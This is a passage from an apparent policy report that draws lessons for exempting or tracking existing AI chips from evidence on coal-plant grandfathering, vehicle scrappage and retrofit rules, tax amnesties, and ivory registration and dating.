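Faster construction makes new plants slightly more attractive than old ones. In September 2026, the EPA separately rolled back emissions rules for power plants, which will probably have a larger effect in the other direction. The rollback will keep old coal plants open longer to supply electricity for AI, according to *Trump’s ‘largest deregulatory action ever’ in the power sector* (Blum, 2026).

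### Modification and transfer triggers for chips

US chip bills would end an old chip's exemption when it changes hands, not when its owner modifies it. A transfer is easier to define than a modification because a sale has a buyer, a seller and usually an invoice, and nobody has to decide whether it was routine. But a transfer can be harder to detect, since a power plant stays in one place and the EPA can measure its emissions, while two small companies can trade a server without any regulator noticing.

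Because the triggers differ, owners of old power plants had a reason to avoid upgrades, while owners of old chips would have a reason to avoid sales. If selling an eight-chip server meant paying $10,000 for an inspection, a sale would make sense only if the buyer valued the server at least $10,000 more than the seller did. Some owners would rent out their chips instead. That may suit a regulator who mainly fears smuggling, because the chips stay with a known owner, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from the renter.

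A modification trigger would make little sense for a single chip, since owners rarely rebuild chips instead of replacing them, but it could matter for a cluster. If a law exempted whole clusters, an owner could replace a fifth of the chips each year and have a new, exempt cluster after five years, much as Duke rebuilt its boilers. Attaching the exemption to each chip's serial number would avoid this problem.

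Chips become obsolete quickly, so exempting them is much less harmful than exempting power plants. The table below assumes that without an exemption a quarter of chips retire each year, which gives an average life of four years, and that an exemption reduces this rate by 60%, as it did for boilers. It also assumes constant retirement rates, although real rates rise with age.

| | Retire each year | Time until half have retired |
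|---|---|---|
| Coal boilers, no exemption | 4% | 17 years |
| Coal boilers, exempt | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Chips, no exemption | 25% | 2.4 years |
| Chips, exempt | 10% | 6.6 years |

The true effect on chips would probably be much smaller, because software tracking is cheap, while pollution controls made up 20% to 27% of the capital cost of a new coal unit. Owners of old boilers also gave up little by keeping them. In Bushnell and Wolfram's data, plants with scrubbers were much newer than those without but had almost the same fuel efficiency. Owners of old chips would give up far more, because new chips improve quickly.

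An exemption suits chips less well than coal plants in one respect, because companies can order chips much faster than they can plan and build a plant. Coal plants take years, so few companies could start one just to beat the September 1978 deadline. The coal exemption also depended on when construction began, so some boilers that opened in the 1980s still qualified. A chip rule that exempted orders instead of deliveries would leave a similar gap.

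## Old vehicles: studies of scrappage payments and required retrofits

Emission standards for cars and trucks, like those for power plants, have mostly applied to new models. Some governments have tried to get older vehicles off the road faster by paying owners to scrap them. California instead ordered owners of old diesel trucks to fit filters and later to switch to newer engines.

### The rules of Cash for Clunkers

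The US Car Allowance Rebate System of 2009, better known as Cash for Clunkers, is the best-studied scrappage program. According to *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles* (Canis 2020), Congress created it deep in a recession to help the auto industry and also to save fuel. An owner who traded in an old car for a new one between July 1 and August 24 got $3,500 or $4,500 off the price.

The old car had to run, be no more than 25 years old and have an official rating of 18 miles per gallon or less. Its owner also had to have registered and insured it for the previous year, so that people couldn't buy a cheap old car just to trade it in. A new passenger car had to get at least 22 miles per gallon, and the buyer received the larger payment if it got at least 10 miles per gallon more than the old one.

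Dealers had to permanently disable the old engine. They drained the oil, poured in a sodium silicate solution and ran the engine until it seized. Scrapyards could sell other parts before crushing the car. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2024) recommends disabling engines in future programs too, since a dealer could otherwise collect the payment and resell the car. A chip buyback would need to test each chip before destroying it, or sellers could hand in replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

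### How many purchases the program only moved forward

The program subsidized 677,842 purchases by an average of $4,209 each. Economists wanted to know how many of these buyers would have bought a new car anyway.

Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared US cities that had many clunkers before the program with cities that had few. They estimated that the program added 370,000 purchases in July and August 2009. Over the next ten months, people in cities with many clunkers bought fewer cars, which offset most of the increase. An earlier draft, Mian and Sufi (2010), covered 957 cities and repeated the calculation with other starting months back to 2004. No other month showed as large a rise or as sharp a drop afterwards.

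Li, Linn and Spiller (2013), in *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"*, used Canada as the comparison and also estimated about 370,000 extra sales, so about 45% of the money went to people who would have bought a new car during those two months anyway.

*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017) used records of all households in Texas to compare owners of cars rated at 18 miles per gallon, who qualified for the program, with owners of cars rated at 19, who did not. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so a difference in their purchases probably came from the program. Nearly 60% of the buyers who used the program would have bought during its two months anyway. Eight months after it ended, the two groups had bought the same number of new cars.

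| Study | Comparison group | Would have bought in those two months anyway | Time until the extra sales reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mian and Sufi | Cities with few clunkers | about 45% | mostly within 10 months |
| Li and colleagues | Canada | about 45% | 6 months |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Texans whose cars just missed the limit | nearly 60% | 8 months |

Hoekstra and colleagues attribute a figure of 55% to Mian and Sufi, but this seems to be the share of purchases that the program caused (370,000 of 677,842). The other 45% of buyers would have bought anyway.

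Each comparison has a weakness. Mian and Sufi assume that the program had no effect in cities with very few clunkers, and the comparison with Canada may be skewed if the two countries' car markets were recovering at different speeds. The Texas comparison is the cleanest, but it describes only people near the cutoff. To earn the full $4,500, the owner of an 18-mile-per-gallon car needed a new one that got 28, while the owner of a 14-mile-per-gallon car needed one that got only 24. The program may therefore have changed more decisions among owners of the least efficient cars.

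Still, all three studies found that the program's extra sales were purchases that buyers would otherwise have made in the following year. Government economists had expected the offsetting drop in sales to take three to five years.

The fuel rules also undermined the aim of helping the auto industry. Hoekstra and colleagues found that buyers chose smaller cars that cost $7,600 less on average, so the program reduced total spending on new cars by about $5 billion in under a year. The new cars got only three miles per gallon more than the ones people would otherwise have bought. Each payment produced environmental benefits worth about $253.

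### Paying for removals that would have happened anyway

A result is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. If Cash for Clunkers led to 370,000 additional purchases in July and August, it paid about $7,700 for each of them, compared with an average of $4,209 per voucher.

These studies measure additional purchases, not additional removals. Someone who was going to buy a new car in August anyway might otherwise have sold the old one to a neighbor, who would have driven it for years. In that case the program removed a working car without causing the purchase. If the old car was already headed for the scrapyard, the program removed nothing extra. Evaluations of a chip buyback should count additional removals, and how long each chip would have kept running matters as much as the number of chips.

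Suppose a government buys 1,000 old A100s for $6,000 each, or $6 million in total.

| Chips | Without the payment | Chip-years removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Owner would have scrapped them this month | 0 |
| 300 | Would have run for one more year | 300 |
| 200 | Would have run for three more years | 600 |

The program would report a cost of $6,000 per chip. But only 500 removals are additional, so it would spend $12,000 for each of those and about $6,700 for each chip-year of use it prevents. If the government could identify half of the chips that were about to be scrapped and refuse to pay for them, it would save $1.5 million and still prevent 900 chip-years of use, lowering the cost per chip-year to $5,000.

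Local car programs have tried to screen out vehicles this way. Access Magazine's *Scrapping Old Cars* describes California buybacks that accepted only cars that ran, had been registered in the region for some time and had a valid smog certificate. The certificate mattered because the owner of a car that failed its smog check might have had to repair it anyway. A chip program could require evidence of recent use, but this would exclude idle chips that the owner might otherwise sell to a smuggler.

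The price affects additionality too. An experimental program in Delaware offered $500 to selected owners of cars built before 1980. Like any uniform price, the offer appealed most to owners of the least valuable cars, which often have little life left. *Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1996) uses a survey of owners to estimate how the lowest price they would accept depended on how long they expected the car to last. *Determinants of Participation in Accelerated Vehicle-Retirement Programs* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1995) models who took part, and notes that a different offer would probably change both the number of participants and the kind of owner who joined.

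A low offer can therefore look cheap while buying mostly cars that would soon have been scrapped anyway. *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality*, a Resources article on the Delaware study, warns that a large program would also raise the price of the remaining old cars. Later sellers would demand more, and some owners might keep a car longer than usual just to sell it to the program.

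### How used-car prices affect scrapping

Strict standards for new cars can also raise used-car prices, which is the first step in the Gruenspecht effect. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) measured how strongly owners respond to these higher prices.

The effect of a car's price on its chance of being scrapped is hard to measure directly because the car's condition affects both. Jacobsen and van Benthem therefore used changes in gasoline prices. When gasoline becomes more expensive, inefficient used cars lose value compared with efficient ones, although their condition has not changed. Registration records then show whether owners scrap more of the inefficient cars.

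The result was an elasticity of −0.7, meaning that a 1% rise in a used car's price lowers its chance of being scrapped by 0.7%. If owners would normally scrap 50 out of 1,000 cars in a year, they would scrap three or four fewer after a 10% price rise. *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior* reports a very similar elasticity using a different method.

Jacobsen and van Benthem then put their estimate into a model of fuel economy standards. They found that 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings disappeared because people kept old cars longer.

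Used chips, like used cars, trade on a resale market, so a tracking rule for new chips could also raise used prices and delay retirement. If a quarter of old chips retired each year and their owners responded as car owners do, a 10% rise in used-chip prices would lower that share to about 23%. Half of the chips would then retire in 2.6 years instead of 2.4. Nobody has measured how strongly chip retirement responds to used prices, but the response would have to be far stronger than for cars to produce delays like those at exempt power plants.

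### California's deadlines for diesel trucks

In 2008 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, adopted a rule for diesel trucks and buses already on the road. It covers those weighing more than 14,000 pounds when fully loaded. CARB's *Enforcement Data* page gives the schedule for vehicles above 26,000 pounds.

| Engine year | Filter required from | Newer engine required from |
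|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | no filter deadline | January 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | no filter deadline | January 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | January 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | January 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2014 | January 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | no separate filter deadline | January 2023 |

A filter traps soot from the exhaust. For engines built from 1996 to 2006, fitting one gave the owner eight more years before the engine had to be replaced. The schedule did not require filters on the oldest engines because they were due for replacement so soon. Lighter trucks also went straight to replacement.

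Trucks that haul containers to and from ports had earlier deadlines under a separate rule. From January 2010, it banned engines built before 1994 and required filters on those built from 1994 to 2003. It required filters on 2004 engines by January 2012 and on 2005 and 2006 engines by January 2013. In January 2014, it banned all of these engines from port work, even those with filters.

An owner who fitted a filter to a 2006 engine at the last moment therefore got one more year at the port. Retrofits were also expensive. Berkeley Lab's *Study of Port of Oakland Truck Emissions Reported at Hearing* reports that owners retrofitted more than 1,300 trucks using $25 million in grants, at up to $19,000 per truck, and paid part of the cost themselves. Some of that investment kept its value because the statewide rule let most filtered engines of this age work elsewhere until at least 2020.

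### Measuring exhaust at the Port of Oakland

In *Effects of Exhaust After-Treatment and Fleet Modernization*, Preble, Harley and Kirchstetter (2016) measured how the port rule changed emissions. They parked a van full of instruments on an overpass and drew in exhaust from trucks driving underneath. A camera recorded each truck's license plate, which they matched to a state register to find its engine year and equipment.

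The instruments measured carbon dioxide and black carbon, the main component of diesel soot. Burning a kilogram of diesel produces about 3.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the ratio of black carbon to carbon dioxide shows how much black carbon a truck emits per kilogram of fuel, no matter how much the exhaust has mixed with air.

Preble, Dallmann and colleagues had reported the first results in *Effects of Particle Filters and Selective Catalytic Reduction* (2015). From 2009 to 2013, the share of port trucks with filters rose from 2% to 99%, and average black carbon emissions fell by 76%, plus or minus 22 points. Some of the decline came from newer trucks, as the median engine age fell from 11 years to six. CARB says in *Study finds truck fleet clean-up dramatically decreases engine emissions* that a comparable improvement could take up to a decade if owners replaced trucks at their usual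 pace.

Retrofitted trucks emitted about 0.34 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel in 2013, roughly 70% less than trucks without filters. But they emitted about seven times as much nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas, because the filters used it to burn off trapped soot.

When Preble and colleagues returned in 2015, 99% of the trucks still had filters, but average black carbon emissions were 12% higher than in 2013, an increase well within the 35-point margin of error. The increase was clearer for engines from 2007 to 2009, whose average emissions had risen by half. Their median emissions had barely changed, which suggests that a few trucks had become much dirtier. A later paper, *In-Use Performance and Durability of Particle Filters on Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks*, reports increases of 50% to 67% for these engines, based on measurements at the port and at a nearby highway tunnel.

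Six percent of the port's trucks emitted more black carbon than a typical truck without a filter, and they produced 65% of the total. Nearly all of them had 2007–2009 engines with factory-installed filters. About 12% of Detroit Diesel engines from these years were in the dirtiest group, compared with 1% of Volvo engines. The measurements don't show how retrofitted filters age, because the 2014 deadline had already forced trucks with those filters out of the port.

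A register of equipment would have shown 99% coverage in both 2013 and 2015, but it would not have shown the failures. Without the dirtiest trucks, emissions would have fallen by 91% since 2009 instead of 73%. Tracking added to old chips could also stop working, so a regulator would need regular replies from each chip as well as a record that its owner had installed the software.

California now requires regular emissions tests for trucks. CARB's *Clean Truck Check (HD I/M)* (2026) says this includes trucks from other states while they operate in California. The EPA has declined to approve the requirement for out-of-state trucks, according to Tank Transport (2026), so only the state can enforce it.

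### Blocking registration

The port's rapid progress was unusual. Only 66% of California's heavy diesel trucks complied with the general truck rule in 2016. The port had far fewer trucks to check, a register of them and grants to offer.

Starting in January 2020, a 2017 state law, Senate Bill 1, required the Department of Motor Vehicles to refuse to register heavy diesel trucks that broke the rule. This strengthened CARB's enforcement, because a computer check at registration renewal meant that owners no longer had to be caught on the road. CARB phased in the checks by model year, beginning with trucks from 2000 and earlier.

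CARB's *Senate Bill 1 Report* (2025) gives the share of trucks that complied each year.

| Trucks registered in | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 66% | 80% | 80% | 83% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Other states | 70% | 75% | 80% | 86% | 88% | 93% | 91% |

Compliance among California trucks rose by 14 percentage points in the first year of the blocks. Among trucks from other states, which California can't refuse to register, it rose by only two. This is fairly strong evidence that the blocks worked, although CARB's *2020 Annual Enforcement Report* (2021) also credits new databases and more outreach to owners. The threat of a block may have persuaded some owners to comply before 2020.

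The 99% compliance figure is high mainly because most trucks were new enough to comply already. Of the 427,211 California trucks in the 2022 count, only 18,935 had engines from before 2007. These were the trucks the rule was meant to change, and 5,711 of them (30%) were still in violation, while the others used exemptions or other permitted options.

Trucks that lost their registration could also have kept running illegally. To check, CARB used license plate readers at ten sites, mostly in Southern California, and again found 99% compliance among California trucks. The readers counted some trucks many times, but the result suggests that few trucks were running illegally on those roads.

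Owners could comply without scrapping an old truck. CARB notes that its rules don't cover selling a noncompliant truck out of state, so some of the pollution probably moved elsewhere. CARB also had to set up a reporting system for owners of vehicles that the check blocked by mistake, such as trucks converted from diesel to gasoline.

AI chips have no yearly registration that a government could refuse to renew, though Representative Foster's proposed operating license could serve a similar purpose.

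Senate Bill 1 also protected truck owners from later rules. The state can't force an owner to retire or retrofit a commercial truck until it is 13 years old or has traveled 800,000 miles, whichever comes later. This gives owners time to recover their investment. The protection ends when the truck is 18 years old, whatever its mileage, whereas the exemption for old power plants has no fixed end.

But the guarantee also covers trucks bought in the future. CARB realized that a company could buy a new diesel truck and be entitled to run it for at least 13 years, so a 2023 rule barred many large fleets from adding diesel trucks starting in 2024. In January 2025, California withdrew its request for federal approval of parts of that rule, and CARB's staff have proposed repealing the requirements for those fleets.

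## Tax amnesties: government records and laboratory experiments

Most owners of old guns, power plants and trucks had acquired them lawfully. A taxpayer with a secret foreign account is more like a company with smuggled chips. Both have already broken the law and would reveal the offense by declaring what they hold. Both can also move their property abroad.

Tax amnesties are the closest match for an amnesty on diverted chips. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* (Gil, Holz and colleagues, 2023) counts 184 of them in 84 countries since 2000. The match is weaker for chips inside China because their holders are mostly beyond the reach of US law, whereas a tax authority can fine or imprison its own residents wherever they keep their money.

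### The American program for offshore accounts

In July 2008, after a former employee revealed that the Swiss bank UBS was helping Americans evade taxes, a US judge let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demand information on the bank's American customers. The government wanted details of 52,000 customers, and UBS eventually agreed to identify 4,450.

The IRS ran its first Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program from March to October 2009. Participants avoided criminal prosecution by paying six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20% of those taxes, and another penalty of 20% of the value of the hidden assets. People already under investigation for tax evasion could not join.

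About 15,000 people came forward, and the IRS collected $3.4 billion. It ran similar programs from 2011 and raised the penalty on the assets each time. According to the IRS (2018), more than 56,000 taxpayers had paid a total of $11.1 billion by March 2018, an average of almost $200,000 each. Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017, and the IRS closed the last program in September 2018.

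Another 65,000 taxpayers used a simpler procedure for people who might not have known about the rules. They had to certify under penalty of perjury that they had not broken the rules willfully, according to the IRS's *Closing the 2014 Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*. A chip amnesty could offer a similar procedure to companies that unknowingly bought smuggled second-hand servers.

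### People who came forward quietly

The official totals leave out people who started reporting their accounts without joining the program. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues looked for them in the annual reports that Americans must file if they have more than $10,000 in foreign accounts.

About 40,000 US residents a year disclosed foreign accounts for the first time from 2005 to 2008. In 2009 the number rose to about 90,000. If the number would otherwise have stayed level, the crackdown caused about 50,000 disclosures. Of these, 15,000 came through the program, and the other 35,000 were "quiet" disclosures made outside it. The 50,000 people disclosed about $100 billion, roughly a tenth of an outside estimate of all American wealth held offshore.

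A 2018 draft by Johannesen and colleagues gives good reasons to think that many of the quiet disclosers had been evading taxes, though some may have paid all along and learned about the form from the publicity. First-time reports tripled among US residents with accounts in tax havens but barely changed among Americans living abroad. Relative to people who had reported their accounts throughout, quiet disclosers had 63% more taxable income from interest, dividends and capital gains a year after their first report than in the year before it. For participants in the program, the increase was 112%. Wages and business income did not rise in either group.

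Quiet disclosure could be much cheaper than the program. Suppose a $1 million account had earned $50,000 a year, taxed at 30%. Ignoring interest, joining the program would cost $308,000: $90,000 in back taxes, $18,000 in penalties on those taxes and $200,000 for the account. A quiet discloser could pay nothing for past years, but if caught would face the usual civil penalty for willfully hiding an account of this size, which was $500,000 for each violation. With back taxes, the total would be $590,000 for one violation or about $3.1 million for six. Leaving aside the risk of prison, quiet disclosure was cheaper on average if the chance of being caught was below 52% with one violation or below 10% with six.

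People's choices fit this calculation. About 45% of program participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10% of those who responded to the crackdown outside the program. About 10% of this second group disclosed an account in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown had not targeted, but almost no participants did. Participants also had larger accounts, which carried a higher risk of prosecution.

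Holders of smuggled chips could do something similar by registering them as ordinary second-hand purchases. A registry that required only serial numbers and locations would probably attract more of these declarations than one that required the original invoice, but it would collect less information about the smugglers.

The study measures the effect of the whole crackdown. The UBS case, new agreements with tax havens and the first disclosure program all came within about a year, so the 2009 jump can't show how many people would have come forward without the program, or without the threat.

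### The Panama Papers and disclosure in Colombia

A leak midway through a Colombian program helps separate the two. From 2015 to 2017, Colombia offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed hidden assets or admitted inventing debts to lower their taxable wealth. The penalty rate was 10% in the first year, 11.5% in the second and 13% in the third.

In April 2016, journalists published the Panama Papers, records from Mossack Fonseca, a law firm that set up offshore companies for clients around the world. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2021), in *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World*, matched the names in the leak to Colombian tax records. *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (2019), an earlier version of the study, compares wealth-tax filers who were named with those who were not, before and after the leak.

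The leak and the events that followed raised the chance that a named person would disclose hidden wealth by 27 percentage points, from about 3%. The taxes these people paid more than doubled. Since both groups could use the same program on the same terms, the offer alone can't explain the difference.

This is the strongest evidence that a personal threat of detection makes people accept an amnesty, but the threat had several parts. The tax authority contacted people named in the leak and asked for documents about their offshore dealings. Three weeks after the leak, Colombia and Panama announced an agreement to exchange tax information, which mattered most to people with Panamanian companies. The study measures the combined effect of these events on clients of one law firm, and people who hid money in other ways might have responded differently.

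A leaked customer list from a chip smuggler could have a similar effect if the people on it could still use the amnesty. The American program's ban on people under investigation might have excluded many of the Colombians who came forward. BIS's self-disclosure policy has a similar limit.

In December 2016 Colombia made tax evasion a crime punishable by up to nine years in prison. Most people who used the program came forward after that, even though they had to pay the highest penalty rate. The new law and the approaching deadline probably both contributed, but everyone faced them at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

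Colombians disclosed wealth worth 1.7% of GDP in total. Two-fifths of the richest 0.01% of taxpayers admitted to hiding wealth. Three years after first disclosing, participants reported 49% more wealth and paid 39% more income tax than expected from comparable changes among other taxpayers.

### Argentina's unusually large amnesty

Argentina's 2016 amnesty revealed far more. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) reports that about 255,000 people and companies declared assets worth $117 billion, four-fifths of them abroad. The foreign assets came to about 17% of GDP. An earlier estimate put all Argentine offshore wealth at 36.5% of GDP, so the amnesty may have reached a little under half of it.

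For most assets above $50,000, participants paid 10% of the value, rising to 15% after December 31, 2016. Most disclosures came that December, just before the increase. The government forgave the unpaid taxes and protected participants from most kinds of prosecution. Evaders caught outside the amnesty owed two to ten times the tax they had avoided and could go to prison. Unlike in the United States, nearly everyone who came forward used the program, probably because it cost much less than the American one and offered more protection than quiet disclosure.

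However, low penalties can't be the main explanation for the amount declared. Argentina's earlier amnesties, in 2009 and from 2013 to 2015, had maximum penalties of 8% and zero, but people declared assets worth no more than 1.3% of GDP in each.

Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo think the biggest change was that Argentina would soon receive information from foreign banks. It had promised in 2014 to join the Common Reporting Standard, under which countries automatically send each other data on foreigners' accounts, and in 2016 it signed agreements with Switzerland, Uruguay and the United States. The expectation of being found was apparently enough to make people declare assets, even though data did not start arriving under these arrangements until 2018, after the amnesty had closed, and Argentina has prosecuted very few people for offshore evasion.

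That explanation can't account for everything people declared. They declared domestic assets worth more than 3% of GDP, although enforcement had not changed for those assets. They also declared foreign real estate worth 2% of GDP, which the agreements did not cover, and assets worth 5.8% of GDP in the United States, which shares data on income but not on account balances. Even allowing for overlap, these categories made up at least two-fifths of the total.

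A new business-friendly government had also cut the wealth tax, advertised the amnesty heavily and promised to spend the penalties on pensions. These changes came at about the same time, and Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo say their study cannot isolate the effect of each one. The comparison with the earlier amnesties does show that a cheap offer was not enough.

Most of the improvement lasted. Five years later, declared wealth was still more than 50% higher than before the amnesty, after adjusting for inflation. Reported income from capital tripled, while wages, rents and business income hardly changed. The study has no comparison group of unaffected taxpayers, but the sudden jump after 14 fairly stable years makes it unlikely that the increase would have happened without the amnesty.

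The government did not deliver what many participants expected. Officials had discussed abolishing the wealth tax starting in 2019, but the government dropped the idea in December 2018. The next government then raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25%. For the richest 0.01% of adults, the average rate rose from 0.25% to 2%, or from $25,000 to $200,000 a year on a $10 million fortune.

Reported foreign assets fell in 2020 and 2021. Some people probably brought money home to get a lower rate, while others became residents of Uruguay. The government could tax these assets because their owners had declared them, much as Canada could ban rifles it had required owners to register.

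### A field experiment on the offer and the threat

Gil and colleagues tested the effects of different messages. In 2020 the Dominican Republic offered to cancel tax debts if taxpayers paid 70% of the amount owed, and let them settle hidden debts for a charge based on their past revenue. The tax authority randomly assigned 125,450 taxpayers with known debts to one of five groups. One group received no message, and the other four received a notice explaining the amnesty, either alone or with an added appeal or warning.

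In the group without a message, 18.3% of taxpayers joined and the average payment, counting those who paid nothing, was $1,925. The table shows how the other groups differed.

| Message | Share joining | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | +1.0 percentage points | +$19 |
| Notice and an appeal to help the country during the pandemic | +0.7 points | +$201 |
| Notice and a warning that this was the last chance | +1.1 points | +$161 |
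| Notice and a warning that nonpayment could lead to prison | +1.4 points | +$491 |

Only the prison warning produced a statistically clear increase in payments, about 25%. It also led to a 42% increase in payments beyond the debts the authority already knew about. These payments are the experiment's measure of hidden debt, so this increase is the most relevant result for smuggled chips.

The "last chance" warning worked better on large employers, raising their participation by about five percentage points, roughly as much as the prison warning did. It had this effect even though the country's earlier amnesties, in 2001, 2007 and 2012, gave taxpayers good reason to doubt that this one would be the last.

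Random assignment makes this the clearest evidence on how a threat changes the response to an amnesty. But everyone in the experiment could join the amnesty, including those who got no message, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. The tax authority also already had the participants on record as debtors, and a threat might have less effect on someone it hasn't identified.

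### What data from third parties adds

A warning can persuade people only if they believe it. Regular reports from banks make detection more likely without requiring investigators to suspect anyone first. Older US agreements with tax havens were weaker because the IRS could request data only about specific people it already had evidence against.

Studies of the Common Reporting Standard come closest to measuring the effect of such reports. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo summarize two from 2024. In Switzerland, Baselgia found that participation in the tax amnesty rose significantly after the country adopted the standard in 2017. In Denmark, Fejerskov Boas and colleagues found a large increase in voluntary disclosures when the standard was introduced in 2016 and 2017. They estimated that the new reporting closed about 70% of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid.

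These studies isolate the effect of data exchange better than the Argentine study does because they focus on its introduction. They still can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the publicity about it, and people could respond before any data arrived.

Chips have no equivalent of this network. Banks must know who owns an account, whereas a server maker may not know who has a machine after it has been resold twice. Data center operators could report the chips in their buildings, but a company that runs smuggled chips in its own building would be reporting on itself. Tax evaders have also found ways around bank reporting, such as buying real estate or moving money to countries that share less information.

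### Whether amnesties weaken later compliance

Critics worry more about what happens after an amnesty than about how many people join. In a 2008 review for the International Monetary Fund, which Gil and colleagues cite, Le Borgne and Baer warn that the harm to future compliance can outweigh the initial revenue. Leonard and Zeckhauser add that pardons may anger honest taxpayers and make the tax system seem less legitimate. Both effects could cost a government more than it gains, since most tax revenue comes from people who were already paying.

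Revenue totals from early American amnesties look better than this criticism suggests, but they include money that the states might have collected anyway. Leonard and Zeckhauser count 20 state amnesties in four years during the 1980s. New York's raised a record $360 million, and Illinois's raised an amount equal to 3.4% of the state's income tax revenue.

Alm and Beck (1993), in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, studied Colorado's revenue before and after its 1985 amnesty. They concluded that a typical amnesty is unlikely to raise much new revenue or do much damage to voluntary compliance. A study of one state's total revenue can detect a large change in behavior but could easily miss a small group who started evading.

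Erdogdu (2022) is much more negative about amnesties. Using data on tax revenue and income inequality in 12 countries, with a focus on Turkey, Erdogdu finds that amnesties have uncertain short-term effects on revenue and almost certainly harm tax justice and income distribution later. "Almost certainly" seems too strong, because governments often turn to amnesties when their finances are already in trouble, and many other policies affect inequality.

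Experiments with real taxpayers have also had mixed results. In the Dominican Republic, messages encouraging people to join an amnesty did not noticeably reduce the income tax they paid over the next two years, although the estimates were imprecise. In the Argentine city of Santa Fe, a simpler notice persuaded more people to join an amnesty and raised more money. But Castro reports in *Do Tax Amnesties Really Work?* that people who joined afterward delayed paying their taxes and may have set a bad example for their neighbors.

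Laboratory experiments let researchers vary enforcement and amnesties separately. In a typical tax experiment, participants receive income, decide how much to report, pay tax on that amount and risk an audit and a fine. *Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) used experiments to study compliance after an amnesty. Compliance was higher when enforcement increased alongside an amnesty than when it increased without one.

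This suggests that an amnesty can add to the effect of a crackdown, possibly because it lets people start complying without exposing what they did before. In other laboratory experiments, in Costa Rica and Switzerland, *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation* (2004) found that compliance rose only when participants had discussed the amnesty and then voted on it. People may accept a pardon for others more readily if they have had a say in it.

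Participants in such experiments are usually students playing for small sums. Alm, Bloomquist and McKee found that students and other people behave similarly in them, which makes the results more credible. But nobody in a laboratory risks prison or the loss of a business, so the experiments are better evidence on the direction of an effect than on its size.

Langenmayr developed a model that predicts that disclosure programs encourage evasion, and tested the prediction with data on bank deposits. According to Johannesen and colleagues' summary of the test, American-owned deposits in offshore centers rose in 2009 relative to a synthetic control group, a weighted combination of comparison cases chosen to match the earlier trend. Langenmayr interprets this as evidence that the American disclosure program was associated with more offshore evasion.

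The result fits the theory, but total deposits don't separate declared accounts from hidden ones. Americans disclosed about $100 billion in foreign accounts that year, so an offshore deposit was not necessarily hidden. The financial crisis could also have led investors to sell shares and hold cash, which would raise deposits without any new evasion.

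## Exempt ivory: dating tests and market investigations

Bans on ivory have nearly always exempted old pieces, and old and new ivory look much the same. Unlike a tax evader, who has to hide an account, a dealer can therefore sell newly poached ivory openly by claiming that it is old.

### What the 1989 ban left legal

In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty that governs trade in endangered species, agreed to ban international trade in African elephant ivory. They left domestic trade to national governments, many of which continued to allow it for older ivory.

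Antiques had the loosest rules. Earth League International's *Operation OX* reports that people in the European Union could trade worked ivory acquired before 1947 without restriction. Dealers in Hong Kong and elsewhere could keep selling stock they had imported before the ban. Governments kept registered stockpiles of tusks, and CITES later let some southern African countries sell part of theirs to Japan and China.

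Nothing on a finished carving shows when the elephant died, so a smuggler can have a fresh tusk carved and sell it as an heirloom. Importers could similarly sell unmarked rifle magazines as pre-ban stock, and some traders later sold new refrigerants as recycled ones.

### Registration in China, Hong Kong and Japan

China set up a registration and licensing system in 2004 and required a photo identity card for any legal carving larger than a trinket. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) quotes a 2012 investigation by the journalist Bryan Christy, who found that dealers kept the cards when they sold carvings and reused them for carvings made from smuggled ivory. The photos were tiny and many carvings had similar religious motifs, so one card could fit several pieces. The cards became valuable enough for dealers to trade them.

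Official assessments before Christy's report were more positive. A CITES team that visited in 2005 called China's system "demonstrably effective", and a 2008 mission reported no irregularities in Shanghai's main tourist area. But an inspector who checks only that each carving has a card will not notice a card reused from another carving.

Hong Kong's licenses recorded the total weight of a dealer's worked ivory instead of each piece, so a dealer could sell 10 kilograms of old carvings without recording the sale and replace them with 10 kilograms of new ones. Japan required owners to register whole tusks, but not cut pieces, before selling them. Until 2019 it accepted a written statement from a relative or acquaintance as proof of a tusk's age. It has since asked for stronger evidence, such as a radiocarbon test. The Japanese government maintains that its market does not contribute to poaching.

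### How radiocarbon gives a date

Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon that occurs naturally in the air. Nuclear weapons tests, mainly in the early 1960s, nearly doubled its concentration, which has fallen steadily since. Plants absorb the carbon, elephants eat the plants, and each new layer of a tusk preserves roughly the carbon-14 level in the air when it grew.

Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016), in *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations*, calibrated the method with 14 elephant hairs of known age. For tissue that grew between 2001 and 2013, they found:

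F = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year

F is the carbon-14 level relative to a standard close to the level before the tests. For example, ivory with an F of 1.0515 grew in about 2011. The date for a single tusk is uncertain by about a year and a half in either direction.

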